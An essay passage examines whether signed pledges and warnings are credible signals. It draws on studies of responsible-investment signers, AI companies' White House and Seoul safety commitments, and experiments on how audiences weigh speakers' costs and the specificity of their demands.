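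Investment offers better data than AI on whether signers believe and act on what they sign. Investors who sign the United Nations Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), which date from 2006, promise to consider environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues in their decisions. Because signers are making a promise about their own conduct, it ought to predict that conduct better than a demand on others would. Researchers can also check whether signers keep the promise, because large investors disclose which shares they own and rating firms score the companies.

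*Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues, 2022) compared the portfolios of signers and non-signers. An earlier version, which PRI described on its website, used 76,335 investor-years (one investor observed for one year) of data from 2003 to 2017. Outside the United States, signers held shares with better ESG scores than non-signers did. American signers' scores were at best similar to those of non-signers, and were worse if the signer had recently performed badly, sold to the general public or joined late.

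The gap outside the United States could come from selection or commitment, but it could also come from national codes on how shareholders should oversee companies. PRI reports that investors are more likely to join after their country introduces such a code. The code might improve their conduct and also make them more willing to sign, even if signing itself had no effect. *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* attributes the American signers' results to commercial motives, uncertainty about their legal duties to clients and a less developed market for ESG investing.

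Kim and Yoon (2021), in *Analyzing Active Managers' Commitment to ESG*, came closer to separating selection from commitment by following funds before and after they signed. On average, the funds' ESG scores did not improve, and the managers did not start buying highly rated shares or selling poorly rated ones. Signers had not been better than other funds beforehand either. There was no sign of selection or commitment in this sample, and clients could learn almost nothing from a signature about how a fund would invest.

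Clients still rewarded managers for signing. Signers attracted inflows of 4.3% per quarter for the next six quarters, according to ThinkAdvisor's *How Committed to ESG Are Asset Managers Really* (2020). That compounds to about 29% if each quarter's inflow is a share of the fund's current size. Signalling theory would predict pooling when every signer gets such a reward, meaning that managers sign whether or not they care about the environment.

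Institutional Investor's *Signing the UN PRI Brings In More Money and Lowers Returns* reports that signers were 30% more likely to stay silent on environmental issues in shareholder votes, even though some managers say they keep shares in badly rated companies so they can vote for improvements. Kim and Yoon say a reasonable reader might call all this greenwashing, though they add that their measures could miss some real efforts. For instance, a manager who privately persuaded a company to clean up a factory might not show up in the data.

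### What AI companies did after promising

AI companies have made similar promises about their own conduct. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 of them, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria and checked each company against them using what it had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole group settled the rest.

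Companies met 53% of the criteria on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored lowest with 13%. The results also depended heavily on the kind of promise.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking or tracing AI-made sound and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on what models can and can't do | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
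| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming, or attacking one's own models to find flaws | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 17% or 23% |

The top score is inflated because half the companies don't make models that produce sound or images, so they got the points without having to do anything. The companies that do make such models still averaged 84%. The bottom score has two values because Wang and colleagues score Palantir inconsistently, giving it zero in one place and full marks in another. With either value, the bottom score is the lowest of the eight.

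Companies tended to keep promises they had commercial reasons to keep anyway. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing information with the government, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology. But a zero doesn't prove that a company broke a promise, because Wang and colleagues used only public documents, and a company has good reason to keep its security arrangements secret.

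Vague promises were hard to score. For example, the companies committed "generally" to protecting children, without saying how. Meta got the point for working with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. A stricter judge could have refused the point, and the promise was too vague to show which score was right.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven companies' business practices fitted the promises better, which would be a selection effect. But they didn't score any company that hadn't signed, or check what the 16 signers were doing before they signed, so their study can't show whether signing changed anything.

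A comparison with non-signers would be difficult because most of the leading American developers signed. xAI is an exception, but Musk announced it only in the same month that the first seven companies made their promises. Researchers could still apply the same 30 criteria to what the signers had published by June 2023. If OpenAI and Anthropic already scored near 80% then, their promises changed little, though the promises would still have helped readers identify the companies with better records.

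### Publishing a safety policy

A promise made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 was easier to check. Sixteen companies, and later four more, agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. By November 2025, eight of the 20 had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

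*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, which evaluates AI models, includes Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu among the companies without a framework. Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the superintelligence statement when his company had not yet published a safety document it had promised. xAI also signed at Seoul, but METR doesn't list it among the companies that failed to publish.

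A company can publish a safety framework without promising much in it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores don't measure whether the companies kept their promises. A framework that combined the best parts of all 12 would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised much more by copying commitments from the others.

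Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development. Several also measure risk against what competitors are doing. In *Two more disclaimers from both policies that worry me*, the keeper of a public report card on these policies asked whether a company has kept the Seoul commitment if it allows itself to abandon its promises when others do worse. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pause pledge. Stelling and colleagues found other commitments that companies had weakened between versions without a clear justification.

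California's SB 53 has since given these documents some legal force. It requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation if they break it, although it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation. The fine makes breaking a promise more expensive, but it also gives companies a reason to write "we may consider pausing" instead of "we will pause". Halting a major training run could easily cost more than $1 million, so the fine alone may not stop a company from breaking even a clear promise.

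## Whether readers give weight to cost and detail

Many early signers of the pause letter did not expect a pause and hoped only to get the attention of regulators or the public. What regulators and the public conclude depends on whether they interpret signatures as they should under signalling theory. A reader learns more from Coxon's resignation than from his signature only if the reader knows what he gave up and reasons that someone who wasn't worried would have waited for the shares.

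A direct test would show people the same AI warning with and without a sacrifice by the person giving it, or with and without a detailed demand. We found no such test among the public or legislators, and no study of how an insider's resignation changes people's views, though some may exist. The AI studies we did find show that warnings can change opinion, but not whether sacrifice or detail contributes to the change.

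### What AI warnings do to opinion

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, the headlines about the threat to humanity raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In the third, the increase was 0.25 points on the same scale, but the effect on a ten-point scale was not statistically significant after adjustment.

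A few alarming headlines had a small effect. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether the headlines distracted people from present harms and found no consistent evidence that they did. They had no reason to vary what anyone had given up to issue a warning or how specifically the warning said what should be done.

Larger changes followed a public event at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of 89 people who were asked the same questions before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised it and 20% lowered it. The audience had chosen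 to come, and without a comparison group we can't tell how much of the change was due to the arguments and how much to the speakers or the mood in the room.

Before the event, 93% of the audience already agreed that AI risk should be a global priority, so agreement could hardly increase. Afterwards, 96% agreed.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which one group reads a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe, large-scale risks. The other packets differ in the kind of AI system they describe and in whether they describe it in human terms, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of cost or detail either.

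Pollsters came closer to varying a feature of a real letter. YouGov asked about a pause on some kinds of AI development, and one version of its question mentioned more than 1,000 signers. Rethink Priorities reports that support was between 58% and 61%, depending on the version. Rethink's own poll said only that "some" technology leaders had signed and added a short opposing view from others, and support was slightly lower. Because Rethink changed two things at once, either the missing number or the opposing view may explain the small difference.

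*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper about mobilising the public, calls the extinction statement the most successful effort so far to capture public and media attention. It finds little strong evidence that such warnings made the public more interested in regulating AI, though nobody knows how much interest there would have been without them. "Concrete" in the paper's title also differs from "specific" as used here, since a warning like "AI may take your job" is concrete but doesn't ask anybody to do anything.

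### A researcher's advice and his electricity bill

Climate research offers a better test of whether people care about an expert's conduct. In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) had 3,646 Americans read about a leading climate researcher giving a talk. He advises the audience to fly less and save energy at home, and recommends one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. Somebody then asks about his own energy use. In one version he has a modest home and a low energy bill, and in the other he has a large home, a high bill and no efficient appliances.

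On a scale from −1 to +1, the researcher with the modest home scored +0.51 for credibility and the one with the large home +0.07. An earlier experiment by the same team, published in 2016, found scores of +0.55 and 0.00.

In the 2019 experiment, after adjusting for participants' own views, high energy use lowered the researcher's credibility by 0.42. Recommending nuclear power lowered it by 0.07, and recommending a stable population by 0.06. His energy use therefore affected his credibility at least six times as much as either recommendation.

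Part of that gap comes from the scale. One of its six items is about whether the researcher's behaviour is consistent with his advice, and when he lives in the large house it plainly isn't. If everyone had switched from strong agreement to strong disagreement on that item alone, his score would have fallen by 0.33. But support for his policy also fell, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, for five of the six policies. The exception was renewable energy, which most people supported anyway.

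The researcher with the modest home hadn't sacrificed much. He paid slightly more for green electricity and had bought efficient appliances. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people punish hypocrisy than that they reward sacrifice.

In a second experiment, with 1,772 people, some participants were told that the researcher had cut his energy use. In one version he had fitted efficient light bulbs and adjusted his thermostat. In another he had moved to a smaller house, insulated it and installed solar panels. In both versions, participants found him about as credible as a researcher who had always used little energy. If they had judged him the way employers judge a degree in Spence's model, the solar panels should have counted for much more than the light bulbs. They seem to have checked whether his conduct fitted his advice without giving much weight to how much the changes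 cost.

These results predict that readers will distrust a company head who warns about AI while racing to build it, and more so if the statement they sign is specific. Altman could keep training models after signing the extinction statement, but if he did so after signing a prohibition, anyone could see the contradiction. Sanders pointed to the same kind of contradiction when he quoted the companies' old promises to them. Coxon resembles the researcher who reformed, so his years of training models shouldn't count against him much.

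The results give less reason to hope that readers will tell large sacrifices from small ones. If light bulbs are enough to win back trust, a company might do the same with a two-week pause, which a company unworried about AI risk could also carry out.

Attari and colleagues also cite a study by Kraft-Todd and others, which found that people promoting home solar panels were far more effective at persuading others to install them if they had installed panels themselves. Buying panels is an expense, so this fits the theory of costly signals better, but an owner can also explain how the panels work and what they save. A researcher who resigns from an AI company has nothing comparable to demonstrate.

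### Which policy the scientist recommends

Attari's researcher always recommended a particular policy, so his audience never heard a vague version. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University did include one. They showed more than 1,200 people statements on Facebook by an invented meteorologist, Dr David Wilson, as Eos reported. ScienceBlog lists the six kinds of statement:

- a recent scientific finding
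- the risks and impacts of climate change
- the pros and cons of different proposals
- a broad call for action
- a call to limit carbon dioxide from coal-burning power plants
- a call to build more nuclear power plants

Only the call for nuclear power lowered Wilson's credibility, and only slightly. The call to limit emissions from coal was about as specific and didn't lower it, so specificity alone doesn't explain the drop. Kotcher and colleagues, whom IFLScience quotes, suggested that people who wrongly blame nuclear power for climate change might reasonably doubt a scientist who recommends it. On this explanation, Wilson lost credibility because he seemed mistaken rather than partisan. In general, conservatives responded to him more negatively than liberals did.

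Being specific didn't help Wilson either. Participants rated him hardly more credible when he called for limits on emissions from coal than when he reported a measurement. This counts only somewhat against the view that specific demands are more credible, because Wilson wasn't described as risking anything, and participants rated his general credibility, not how worried he was.

*Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) tested how 2,453 Americans judged a scientist who gave only information, or who also proposed an uncontroversial or a controversial solution, across four topics. Beall and colleagues later found errors in their data and published new figures in a *Correction* (2019). In the corrected results, a controversial solution lowered the scientist's credibility by 0.38 for flu and raised it by 0.26 for severe weather. The differences for marijuana (−0.17) and climate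 change (−0.01) were not statistically significant. Credibility depended a good deal on the motives people saw in the scientist, especially whether he wanted to serve the public or persuade it.

Going by these two experiments, a vague AI statement will rarely damage a signer's credibility, while the effect of a specific one will depend on the policy the signer endorses. A call for safety tests might have the same effect as Wilson's call to limit emissions from coal. A call for a prohibition might have the same effect as his call for nuclear power, at least among readers who expect advanced AI to cure diseases. The same statement could therefore raise a signer's credibility with some readers and lower it with others.

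Kotcher's experiment did not test acts more dramatic than a post, such as a rally or civil disobedience. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* describes a long dispute about such acts. Supporters say activism signals urgency and conviction, while opponents fear scientists will lose their reputation as honest brokers. Many scientists seem ready to take the risk. *Out of the labs and into the streets* cites a global survey in which almost half of the participants said they were willing to take part in civil disobedience.

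Both sides could be right. Getting arrested may convince readers that a scientist is worried without convincing them that her worry is justified.

### Petitions with jars and balls

Wilson and the climate researcher each spoke alone, so neither case shows how people read a long list of names. Battaglini and colleagues studied how people respond to the number of supporters, using a game played by 177 people in a New York University laboratory and 721 online. A computer secretly picks one of two jars. The Silver Jar has 60 silver and 40 gold balls, and the Gold Jar has the reverse. Each "citizen" sees the colour of one ball and can then send a free message, "Do not choose the Silver Jar." A "policy maker" learns only how many citizens sent it, then chooses a jar.

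In the low-conflict version, both sides earned similar amounts for a correct choice of either jar. In the high-conflict version, a correct choice of gold earned citizens $18 and the policy maker $1, while a correct choice of silver earned citizens $1 and the policy maker $8. A wrong choice cost everyone $2. Citizens in the high-conflict version therefore had a reason to protest even after seeing a silver ball. The table shows how often they did so in groups of five.

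| Setting | Conflict | Protested after a gold ball | Protested after a silver ball | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Low | 89% | 15% | 5.9 |
| Laboratory | High | 83% | 35% | 2.4 |
| Online | Low | 92% | 12% | 7.7 |
| Online | High | 89% | 40% | 2.2 |

In theory, the messages should have revealed nothing when conflict was high, giving a ratio of 1. People were more honest than that, which supports the case that cheap talk can be informative. The policy makers also behaved roughly as the theory predicts for readers. They responded less to the messages when conflict was high, and in the low-conflict games their choices changed most when the number of messages rose from two to three.

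At the same level of conflict, policy makers facing 50 citizens were not significantly more likely than those facing five to make the choice a fully informed person would have made. This comparison rests on only one session with 50 citizens at each level of conflict.

Protesting was always free in the game and the message was always the same, so it didn't test whether cost or detail matters. It does predict that a minister will take even a free, vague statement seriously if he thinks the signers want what he wants, and will discount any statement from people who don't. A specific demand can hurt the signers' credibility with him by revealing that they want something different. A minister who wants his country to lead in AI might listen to signers who call the risk a priority, but dismiss a call for prohibition because he thinks its signers would have made it on almost any evidence. The players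 knew each other's exact dollar payoffs, whereas a minister has to guess what a signer such as Altman wants.

In an experiment that Battaglini and colleagues summarise, Wouters and Walgrave showed Belgian politicians altered television news about protests. They found that a protest's size and the protesters' agreement with each other affected the politicians' attitudes. Vague statements should attract more signers, while specific ones should show more agreement among them. The pacing letter attracted many signers, but their comments conflicted, so a politician who saw only the number of signatures would be more impressed than one who read the comments.

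### A demand that someone can use

Detail may affect a statement's influence on policy differently from its credibility. *Loud and Clear* (Fassiotto and Soule, 2017) studies what gets the attention of the US Congress, using data on women's protests from 1961 to 1995. Protests with a focused, clear message were more likely to affect policy than unfocused ones. The strength of the signal also mattered, as earlier research had found.

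A clear message need not be a specific one, so Fassiotto and Soule's result doesn't necessarily favour specific AI statements, though it seems to. A legislator might find the extinction statement more focused because it makes a single point, and the pause letter more useful because it makes a definite demand. It is also hard to separate cause from effect in historical data. Organisers may focus their message when a bill is already before Congress, in which case the bill explains both the clear demand and the attention from Congress.

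If detail does make a demand easier to act on, that benefit could outweigh a fairly large loss of trust. Suppose 60% of legislators trust the signers of a vague statement, and a tenth of those find something in it to support, or 6% of all legislators. Suppose a detailed demand reduces trust to 45%, but half of the legislators who still trust the signers back the proposal, or 22.5% of all legislators. If half continued to back it, trust would have to fall below 12% before the detailed demand won less support than the vague statement.

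But the legislators who stop trusting the signers may all belong to one party. A bill that needs votes from both parties could then gain supporters and still fail. The loss of trust may also carry over to the signers' next warning, as thezvi believes happened after the pause letter. Including signers from both parties can reduce the risk of alienating one of them. The call for a prohibition, which both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed, is hard to dismiss as one party's project.

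### From climate scientists to AI signers

Attari's participants could easily judge whether the researcher followed his own advice, because they pay electricity bills too. But few people know what an unvested share is, or whether halting a training run for two weeks is a serious loss. Readers may therefore give AI insiders less credit for their sacrifices than the climate results suggest, unless a journalist explains those sacrifices.

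Opinions about AI may also be less settled. Rethink Priorities worried that its poll had collected "pseudo-opinions" on a complicated subject that was new to most respondents. Such opinions may change easily when a pollster rewords a question, and may easily change back. Attari and colleagues didn't test how long their effects lasted or whether people acted on their answers. Their online participants were unusually liberal, with about 40% calling themselves liberal and 14% conservative. They also cite research showing that legislators respond far more to organised activists than to public opinion.

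Researchers could use a similar design to test directly how readers respond to AI risk statements. Half of the participants would read a vague warning and half a detailed demand. Within each half, some would be told that the signer had given up valuable shares and others that the signer had kept them. Researchers should ask separately whether participants think the signer is worried, think AI is dangerous and support the proposal, since cost and detail may affect these answers differently.

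Researchers would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in support when support is near 50%. Testing whether a sacrifice changes support by five points more when the text is detailed would take four times as many, somewhat more than the 10,800 Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Even if all 535 voting members of Congress took part, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more.
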